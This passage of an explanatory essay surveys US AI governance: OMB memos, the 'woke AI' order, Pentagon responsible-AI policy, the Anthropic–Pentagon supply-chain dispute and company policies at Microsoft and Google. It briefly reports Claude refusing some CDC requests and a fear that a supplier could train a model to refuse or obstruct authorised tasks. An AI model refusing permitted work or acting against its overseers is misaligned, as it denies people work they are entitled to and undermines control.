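- Manage: it ranks the risks, decides what to do about them and keeps watching. It may withdraw the software.

The decision at the end of the Map stage is close to Dignum's question of whether to build a system at all, so a risk framework can include that question.

But NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable. If the agency decides that it can tolerate wrongly refusing one eligible claimant in ten, it can carry out all four functions and keep the software. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) argues that an organisation with a high risk tolerance could adopt the framework and do little or nothing. Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint, so this isn't a neutral comparison. The criticism is also a little unfair, because NIST advises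 organisations to stop developing or using a system when severe harm is occurring or imminent. However, an organisation that ignores this advice faces no penalty under the framework.

### M-24-10: rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies. Two laws already required it to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. In October 2023, an executive order by President Biden also required it to set minimum practices, drawing on the Blueprint and NIST's framework. In response, OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as M-24-10.

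Friedler and Selbst show that the memo draws more on the Blueprint than on NIST's framework. Some of its sentences about testing are the same as the Blueprint's, and its definition of rights-impacting AI closely follows the Blueprint's scope. The memo and the Blueprint also specify which effects on people call for protection, whereas NIST leaves that to each organisation.

M-24-10 had two labels for AI that needed extra care. AI was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, as software that controls a dam could. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to critical services. OMB listed uses it presumed to fall under each label. Decisions about eligibility for benefits were on the rights-impacting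 list, and medical devices were on both.

Agencies had to follow nine practices for a system with either label. Before using the system, an agency had to assess its purpose, benefits, risks and data; test it in realistic conditions; and have someone outside the project review it. The agency also had to train the operators, arrange human oversight of significant decisions and publish a plain-language description. Once the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year and deal with any new risks.

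The rights-impacting label added six more:

- Look for unfair differences between groups and reduce them.
- Consult affected communities.
- Keep monitoring for discrimination.
- Tell people when the use of AI led to a decision against them.
- Offer human review of such decisions.
- Let people opt out and deal with a human instead.

These duties suit systems that make decisions about individuals, but not systems such as a dam's control software, which nobody can opt out of. Agencies had to offer human review and an opt-out only where practicable, and they didn't have to offer an opt-out from software used solely to detect fraud.

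An agency that didn't meet the minimum practices by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it had an extension or a waiver. OMB also told agencies not to use AI if its benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh its risks. Where an agency couldn't quantify the benefits, its assessment was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, which could include hiring more claims officers.

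But the government was overseeing its own compliance. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. When commenters on the draft proposed making agencies' budgets depend on compliance, OMB (2024) replied that it already had several ways to oversee agencies.

In M-24-10, OMB also encouraged but did not require agencies to use AI for broader goals, such as reducing food insecurity and protecting democracy and human rights. This was the part of the memo most focused on promoting values.

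Friedler and Selbst give a practical reason why the binding part is mostly procedures. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. OMB couldn't write a rule for each use and lacked the expertise to judge the results, so it set requirements it could check. For example, OMB can easily confirm that an agency consulted claimants, but not whether the agency took them seriously.

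Canadian government agencies instead fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which determines how much scrutiny a system gets and who must approve it. Mitigation lowers the score, so an agency can compensate for a weakness in one area with a strength in another. OMB's minimum practices work more like the constraints in value-sensitive design, because an agency without a waiver can't use good security to justify skipping testing.

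### M-25-21: one high-impact category

The duties in M-24-10 applied for only four months. On 3 April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) rescinded them and gave agencies a year to document a new set.

Friedler and Selbst were surprised by how much survived. Agencies still have chief AI officers and public inventories of their AI, and must still stop using systems that don't meet the minimum practices. But a single label, "high-impact", now covers significant effects on rights, access to services, health, safety, infrastructure and strategic assets. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* says this simplifies agencies' internal assessments.

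OMB reduced the 15 practices to seven: testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, human review or appeal, and public feedback. Part of the reduction comes from merging old practices. For example, independent review is now part of the impact assessment.

OMB also made it easier to take a system out of the category. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a system on the presumed list didn't need the minimum practices, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, though the agency must still publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. Agencies should let people opt in and out of these pilots when possible.

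### What changed for one benefits tool

Both memos' lists include the software that recommends decisions on disability claims, so the agency must apply the minimum practices to it under either memo. The table shows what the agency must do for claimants under each.

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Yes; don't use the software unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Yes; an official signs to accept the risk |
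| Independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Compare results between groups | Yes; reduce disparities that are unlawful, reflect harmful bias or decrease equity | No separate duty; where feasible, look for effects that may break civil rights law |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |
| Tell claimants that AI led to a refusal | Yes | No |
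| Human review or appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Opt out and deal with a human | Yes, where practicable | No, except in some pilots |
| Stop if the software falls short of the minimum practices | Yes | Yes |

A claimant can still ask for a human review, and other laws often require a refusal letter to explain how to appeal. But claimants may not know that software was involved, and those who don't are unlikely to argue that it misread a medical record.

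The new wording on discrimination matters most for disparities that are harmful but lawful. Suppose 10,000 eligible people claim the benefit, 1,000 of them in rural areas. The software wrongly recommends refusing 120 of the rural claimants (12%) and 360 of the other 9,000 (4%). Living in a rural area isn't a protected characteristic under federal discrimination law. But the Biden administration's definition of equity included people in rural areas, so under M-24-10 the agency had a reason to look for the gap and a duty to reduce it. Under M-25-21, the agency must monitor the software's performance but has no specific duty to compare these two groups.

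Even for protected groups, the administration takes a narrower view of what is unlawful. An executive order of April 2025 states that disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule, violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst reply that this is not current law. They also consider disparate impact much more important for algorithms than the rules against intentional discrimination.

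### The case for the changes and against them

The administration argues that excessive caution deprives the public of better services. OMB tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements, get more value for taxpayers and keep risk management proportionate to the risk. According to a White House fact sheet that MeriTalk quotes, chief AI officers should be "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". If the software could cut the wait for a disability decision from six months to one, each month of extra paperwork would keep people waiting longer for money they are entitled to. India's preference for innovation over restraint rests on similar reasoning.

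The administration also appeals to equality. It argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to take race into account to avoid lawsuits, when they should treat people as individuals. On this view, a duty to reduce every gap between groups could itself lead to discrimination.

Friedler and Selbst think the removal of notice and opt-outs shows a move from individual rights towards general risk management. They also criticise the instruction to implement "appropriate mitigations" as vague enough to let officials do very little. They concede that some cuts are hard to interpret, because M-25-21 is shorter overall (about 9,700 words, down from its predecessor's 14,700) and merging the two categories made some passages redundant. But the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear, which they take as a sign that OMB meant to weaken the protections against discrimination.

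The administration's cost argument is stronger for some of these cuts than for others. Keeping a human alternative to every system could be expensive, and M-24-10 already allowed waivers for undue hardship. But telling claimants about the software would add perhaps a sentence to a letter the agency has to send anyway.

Both administrations described their rules as supporting responsible AI. M-25-21 lists "human flourishing" among its aims, alongside economic competitiveness and national security. Allen and colleagues also start from human flourishing but conclude that people need more say over technology, whereas M-25-21 gives claimants less say.

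### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

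The order justifies this with examples of models that distorted facts for the sake of diversity, including one that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in generated pictures. The administration argues that the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies build but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda.

OMB issued M-26-04, its guidance on the order, in December 2025. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Contracts for language models must now require compliance with the two principles. Vendors also have to supply basic documentation, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model, and give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

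This rule is values-led because it starts from qualities a model should have, not from measured harm to particular people. It is therefore open to the objection that somebody powerful has to choose the values. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist the order as an attempt to control what their models say. Few people object to truthfulness, but neutrality is harder to define, and the order names only one side's ideas as an example of dogma. However, companies can still sell other models to everyone else, and the order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle partly through disclosure, such as by disclosing the instructions they give a model.

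The order wouldn't affect the benefits software if the software used an older statistical method. If the agency bought a language model to read the claims, the contract would need terms about ideological neutrality, but the agency still wouldn't have to tell claimants that it used the model.

### What applies in December 2026

The year that M-25-21 allowed for documenting the minimum practices ended on 3 April 2026. Under its terms, an agency now has to do the following for its benefits software:

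- meet the seven practices, obtain a waiver or stop using the software
- publish a summary of any waiver, and review the waiver every year
- list the software in its public inventory, which it must update at least annually
- include the terms on truth-seeking and neutrality in new contracts, if the software uses a language model

The intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. M-25-21 also doesn't cover AI in national security systems, for which the Pentagon and others have separate policies. The memo itself gives the public no rights, so a claimant could complain that an agency had skipped its impact assessment but would need another law to sue.

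NIST's framework may change too. The administration's AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the "woke AI" order, called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. An obvious target is a category under the Govern function on prioritising diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in organisations' workforces. Deleting it would leave the seventh property, fairness with harmful bias managed, in place.

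NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework yet. Saxton's cross-reference, last checked on 10 November 2026, still uses version 1.0 from January 2023, but this is weak evidence because a practitioner's website could miss a recent change. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST launched a service in July that grades models' performance in selected areas, but this doesn't replace the framework.

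### The renamed safety institutes

In 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their government AI institutes. In February the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

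The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center tests models for "demonstrable risks", including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its job also includes opposing what the Commerce Department considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

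Lutnick didn't list the subjects the center would drop, but an earlier document gives some indication. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement. The agreement no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills NIST expected of them, and it gave priority to reducing "ideological bias".

These changes narrow the task of both institutes and reverse some of the concept creep that Fearnley and Habli described. The institutes still work on preventing harm, but they no longer emphasise discrimination. In the United States, the agency that uses benefits software is therefore mainly responsible for finding out whether it discriminates.

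## The Pentagon's two definitions of responsible AI

The Pentagon, which sets its own policy for national security systems, has defined responsible AI in two ways. Between 2020 and 2022 it defined the term through ethical principles and a plan for applying them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth kept the term but told the department to use "objective" models, with no limits on their use beyond those set by law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to sell on those terms, and the resulting court case was still going on in November 2026.

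### Trust as a way to speed up adoption

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Suppose the Army has software that searches drone footage for vehicles that may be missile launchers. The principles ask roughly the following of it:

- Responsible: Army staff use judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use the software.
- Equitable: the Army takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
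- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how the software works and can audit its data and design.
- Reliable: the software has well-defined uses, and the Army tests that it is safe, secure and effective in them.
- Governable: operators can switch the software off if it behaves in ways nobody intended.

Most of this is about preventing harm. The principles don't require anyone to ask whether the Army should have such software, though the fourth limits where the Army may use it. If the Army has defined and tested the software only for deserts, it shouldn't use the software over a city.

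In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memo and added six tenets for carrying them out. They cover governance, soldiers' trust in AI, product development and purchasing, product requirements, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce. According to RSIS's *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022), Hicks considered it critical to create a "trusted ecosystem" for AI. The tenet on cooperation also includes the broader aim of working with allies on global norms "grounded in shared values".

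The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry out most of the work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*. Responsible AI is supposed to make systems more accurate and more trusted, which makes people less hesitant to use them and so speeds up adoption.

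For example, suppose the launcher software finds 90 of 100 launchers in a test. Analysts who know only that figure may recheck all the footage, in which case the software saves them no time. If the testers also report that it found 78 of the 80 launchers on open ground but only 12 of the 20 under trees, the analysts can rely on it over open ground and concentrate on the woods.

This argument makes responsibility a means to faster adoption, so it supports a check only if the trust gained speeds adoption more than the check slows it. If soldiers already trusted the software, perhaps too much, the argument would give the Army no reason to test it, though the ethical principles would still require the test.

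### The memo of 9 January 2026

Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, issued under the administration's new name for the department, is a six-page memo about adopting AI faster. The Department of War (2026) devotes one paragraph of it to responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The paragraph sets two requirements for the models that the department uses:

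- They must not have ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers. Hegseth adds that diversity, equity and inclusion and "social ideology" have no place in the department.
- They must be free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is a list of things that a customer agrees not to do with a product.

The memo gave the CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for model objectivity, a primary criterion for buying models. The under secretary in charge of acquisition had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The CDAO must also bring all the department's existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

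The rule about tuning resembles the civilian order on "woke AI" and has the same weakness, since Hegseth doesn't define objectivity. A benchmark for the launcher software could measure how often the software is right, but it is much harder to write one for a language model that helps an intelligence officer judge whether a foreign protest movement is legitimate.

The rest of the memo is about speed. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He wants the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The ethical principles and tenets came from memos, so the board could probably waive procedures that are based only on them.

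Hegseth neither mentions the five principles nor repeals them. In October 2026 GAO still described responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them, and treated the January memo as a clarification. An official who runs an AI project therefore has both definitions to work with:

| | Principles, tenets and Pathway (2020–22) | January 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
| How to adopt AI faster | Earn users' trust through testing and oversight | Remove barriers and accept more risk |
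| What to measure | Performance in defined uses, before and after deployment | Speed of deployment, objectivity, use and effect on missions |
| Which uses to refuse | Unlawful ones, and those the system isn't reliable enough for | Unlawful ones |
| What to do about a system that misbehaves | Be able to switch it off | No new rule |

The definitions share a goal, and much of the disagreement between them is about whether checks speed up adoption or slow it down. The answer must vary by system. Suppose a base has new software for spotting attacking drones, and further tests would take six months, during which the base expects 100 attacks. Lookouts would miss ten of the drones and the software four, so waiting would let six more through. If the untested software would also lead gunners to fire on two friendly helicopters, the base may do better to wait, though nobody would know about that danger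 without some testing.

In his statement, Hegseth settles this comparison in advance for every system. His position is most convincing when an enemy is about to gain an advantage and the software's mistakes are easy to undo. The launcher software's mistakes are easy to undo only if someone checks its results before anyone fires.

### Which values the new definition promotes

Hegseth rejects "utopian idealism", but his memo promotes at least three values. One is military dominance, which he wants to achieve through speed and lethality, and another is truthfulness. The third is that the government, not its suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. The memo also quotes an executive order that lists human flourishing among the purposes of American dominance in AI.

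This definition looks values-led because it aims at a good, covers the whole institution and applies before the department buys anything. But it has little in common with the programme of Allen and colleagues, who want people to have more say over technology. Shaping institutions around chosen values can serve military power as easily as democracy.

In the memo, Hegseth compares two risks and counts delay as a harm, as in the Indian case for innovation over restraint. But the memo isn't harm-led in the usual sense, because it doesn't require anyone to find out whom a system might hurt, how badly or how often. That work depends on the earlier guidance, which the CDAO's review could remove.

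A defender could reply that the law already protects people from harm. The laws of war prohibit attacks on civilians and attacks that would do them excessive harm, and the Constitution limits searches of Americans. These limits are firmer than an ethical principle and come from treaties and legislatures, not from a company or a committee of ethicists. This is a reasonable case for using the law as a minimum standard, but a less convincing one for requiring nothing more, because a lawful attack can still rely on software that is wrong one time in five. The department also makes the initial judgement about what is lawful, often in secret.

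### What the auditors found in October 2026

GAO published its report on 14 October 2026, after an audit that began two years earlier. It surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, and asked each about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents. CDAO officials counted 378 uses in total in February 2026 and, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), thought the true number was probably higher. GAO warned that its results can't be generalised to the uses it didn't survey.

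Every respondent had taken at least one step towards governing its system responsibly, and nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. The answers about particular systems were less reassuring:

- Four respondents said that none of their system's requirements matched the responsible AI tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said that someone would.
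- Six had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not.

The last answer could mean that the four systems are low-risk or that their developers didn't check for risks. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were also at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). She added that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction, so a project that doesn't follow them isn't necessarily breaking a rule.

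GAO's findings about the central organisation are stronger because they don't depend on a sample. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April 2026, four years after the department published the Pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

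The Responsible AI Working Council, where the department's different parts are supposed to solve problems together, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during the gap, officials from four organisations ran into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what others were doing. Other problems had different causes: the Marine Corps couldn't get responsible AI tools on its classified networks, and the Air Force said that suppliers of proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

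The Pentagon had left much of its earlier definition unimplemented before Hegseth's memo replaced it. The survey ran from June to August 2025, and the council stopped meeting more than a year before the memo, under the previous administration, so the memo is not to blame for most of this. Because the department never fully tried thorough checks, the findings provide little evidence about whether they speed up adoption.

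GAO recommended that the CDAO address the division's staffing and give the council a charter that defines its responsibilities and meeting schedule. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations. One of these was to set a timeline for defining who belongs to the AI workforce. The department only partly agreed with it, and GAO still listed it as open in September 2025. The department accepted both new recommendations in an email but, according to NPR, had not carried them out by 22 October.

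### Anthropic's two restrictions

The "any lawful use" clause has had a more visible effect. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

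The dispute began before the January memo. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in the autumn of 2025. The memo made this demand policy for every supplier, which made an exception for Anthropic harder to grant. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the department exclude it as a supplier, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

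Anthropic's restrictions are separate from its policy on catastrophic risks, and the arguments for them differ. It argued against autonomous warfare mainly because of the harm it could cause. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and a mistake could have grave consequences. Better technology could in principle remove that objection.

The case against mass surveillance rested more on values, and a more reliable model would make the problem worse. Anthropic argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency may lawfully hold records on a million Americans, and its 50 analysts can each read 100 records a week. They would need almost four years to read them all, so most people keep some privacy because reading is slow. A model could read them all in a day without anyone breaking the law. Amodei said publicly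 that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

The Pentagon's main argument also appeals to democracy. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but they did not elect Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. This is the familiar objection that somebody powerful has to choose the values, and it applies to companies at least as much as to governments.

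Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office now includes the CDAO, raised a more practical objection, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. A commander with minutes to act can't depend on reaching a supplier by phone. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and the two worked together to solve the problem.

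In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over the military's lawful uses of it.

The democratic argument is strongest for decisions about particular operations, which Amodei agreed belong to the military. It is a weaker reason to require a company to sell its product for every purpose. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, as Hegseth himself pointed out, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Congress is the right body to update surveillance law if it is out of date, but until it does, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the people under surveillance with only the protection existing law gives them.

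### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The law at issue in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition.

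Much of the ruling is about what Anthropic could do. The company couldn't see the military's requests to Claude, or change a model or shut it down once the department had deployed it. Its two restrictions were written terms that it had no technical means to enforce. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". Lin agreed, however, that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

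The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary and authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

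That case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers attempts to sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the majority held that manipulating a system doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop hostile actors who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a company becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the department finds unreasonable.

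The statutes are worded differently, so a company could be a supply-chain risk under one and not the other. The courts' disagreement about the Constitution is harder to reconcile, because the appeals court found that Hegseth had also stayed within constitutional limits. The appeals court also deferred more to the Pentagon on national security. In April, it had refused to suspend the designation after weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

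Lin's findings give little reason to fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a battle. The Pentagon has more reason to worry that the company could train its next model to refuse certain tasks. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it, which should catch many such changes. But Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, and with less time for testing, the Pentagon has to trust its suppliers more.

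On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

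## Company policies at Microsoft, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had its own rules about what customers may do with Claude. Other AI companies also have rules, but companies use the word "responsible" for different kinds of rules. Microsoft turns six values into requirements for its product teams. In 2018, Google listed AI applications it would not pursue, and it dropped the list in 2025. Anthropic uses the word for a policy on catastrophic risks. All three wrote these rules voluntarily and have since rewritten them.

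### Microsoft: from principle to requirement

Microsoft's principles are accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. It wrote its first Responsible AI Standard in 2019 but found it vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In June 2022, it released a second version that divides the six principles into 17 goals (Microsoft, 2022). Each goal is an outcome that teams must work towards, such as human oversight, and has a set of required steps (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft also matches particular steps with tools, such as software that measures differences between groups.

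One of the three fairness goals covers AI that affects who gets jobs, housing, health care and similar opportunities. A team building the CV software would have to do roughly the following:

1. Identify groups that the software might treat differently, including combinations such as disabled women.
2. Check whether the data represent those groups, and collect more if they don't.
3. Set a target for the largest acceptable difference between the groups' selection rates.
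4. Measure the rates, and revise the data or the model to reduce the difference.
5. Record any factors that justify the remaining difference, and publish both for customers.
6. Decide how often to measure again.

Suppose the team sets a target of at most five percentage points for the difference. The first version of the software selects 30% of men and 20% of women, and a retrained version selects 28% and 21%. The difference is still seven points, but under this goal the team can release the software if it documents and discloses the difference. Microsoft admits that fairness may appear to reduce performance and that it is "seldom clear how to make such trade-offs", and tells teams to consult a lawyer.

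The team also chooses its own target. With a target of ten points, the first version would have passed, although it fails the four-fifths rule. Because the target limits only the difference between the groups, the team could also meet it by selecting 20% of men, without helping any women. Microsoft's goal for quality of service, which covers products such as speech recognition, partly avoids this problem by letting teams also set a minimum level of performance for every group.

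Microsoft's requirements are weaker where a value is harder to measure. For software that describes or depicts people, teams must evaluate the risk of stereotyping and tell customers about it, but don't have to set a standard the software must meet before release. Microsoft notes that methods for reducing this risk are less advanced. It recommends working with members of affected groups but doesn't require it, and this is similarly voluntary under the EU's AI Act.

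Microsoft is stricter about whether a product works. If evidence shows that a system isn't fit for one of its intended uses, the team has to either stop advertising that use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

### Sensitive uses and the end of emotion inference

Every team must complete an impact assessment early, usually when defining the product's purpose, and get approval before development starts. The team must explain how the system will solve a problem, but it doesn't have to show that the problem needs AI.

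Some projects also go to a central Office of Responsible AI as "sensitive uses". A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of three things:

- have a major effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights

The CV software would qualify because it affects who gets a job. The office can add requirements, and it decides how to proceed if a system for a sensitive use fails the tests specific to that use. Uses on a separate "restricted uses" list have fixed requirements.

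The clearest case of Microsoft giving up a capability came with the 2022 Standard. Microsoft stopped selling estimates of people's emotions, age and gender from pictures of their faces, as IAPP's *Microsoft unveils framework for responsible AI* (2022) reported. New customers could no longer get the estimates, and existing customers could use them until June 2023. New customers also had to apply for access to the rest of Microsoft's face service. Microsoft kept some of the capability for its own Seeing AI app, which describes the surroundings to blind people.

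Microsoft's blog post gave three reasons: experts don't agree on what emotions are, inferences from faces may not carry over between regions and groups, and the technology raises privacy concerns. The first two are about whether the product works. Software might recognise a smile in 99 of 100 photographs and still measure happiness poorly, because people also smile when they are nervous, as job applicants do. Testing how accurately it detects smiles wouldn't reveal this problem, but the Standard requires documentation of how well an output represents the concept behind it, which could reveal it.

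The withdrawal came more than two years before the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and school took effect. It also covered shops and advertising, which the EU's ban doesn't. But it applied only to Microsoft's product, so a customer who wanted emotion scores could look for another supplier.

### Microsoft's 2026 report

Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a version with one chapter on the AI that Microsoft develops and, for the first time, another on the AI it uses or deploys for others. Core requirements apply to all models, platforms and applications, and extra ones apply in particular cases, such as AI agents or chatbots that people may become emotionally attached to.

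Microsoft's 2022 Standard has a chapter for each of the company's principles. The new Standard groups its requirements under mapping, measuring and managing risk, three of the four functions in NIST's framework. Microsoft still calls its principles the "north star", but its teams now follow a process organised around risk.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has handled more than 1,900 submissions about sensitive uses since 2019, almost a quarter of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. These figures count reviews and don't measure how often reviewers stopped anything.

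The report's case studies give a better idea of what reviews change. Copilot Health, which answers questions about users' health, went through a sensitive use review. The team worried that an answer could be correct and still dangerous because the user had left something out. For example, someone who asks about calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, had more than 250 clinicians help evaluate it, and at first released it only to selected American adults.

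Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, also has limits on its use. It refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics, so an employer can't simply ask it which of two workers to dismiss, even if its answer would be accurate.

The case study on Microsoft's image generators covers a narrower set of harms. The developers named explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. To protect children, they made a filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. The case study doesn't mention stereotyping, which the 2022 Standard covers for any system that depicts people. Microsoft may have tested for it separately, since its central benchmarks include the fair representation of people. But a customer can't tell from the case study whether the generator draws nurses as women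 and engineers as men.

### Google's two sets of principles

Google wrote its AI principles after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it was developing software to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned in May. Google published the principles in June.

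*AI at Google: our principles* set seven objectives for AI and named four kinds of application Google would not pursue. The February 2025 version, *AI Principles*, replaced both lists with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the two versions by subject.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
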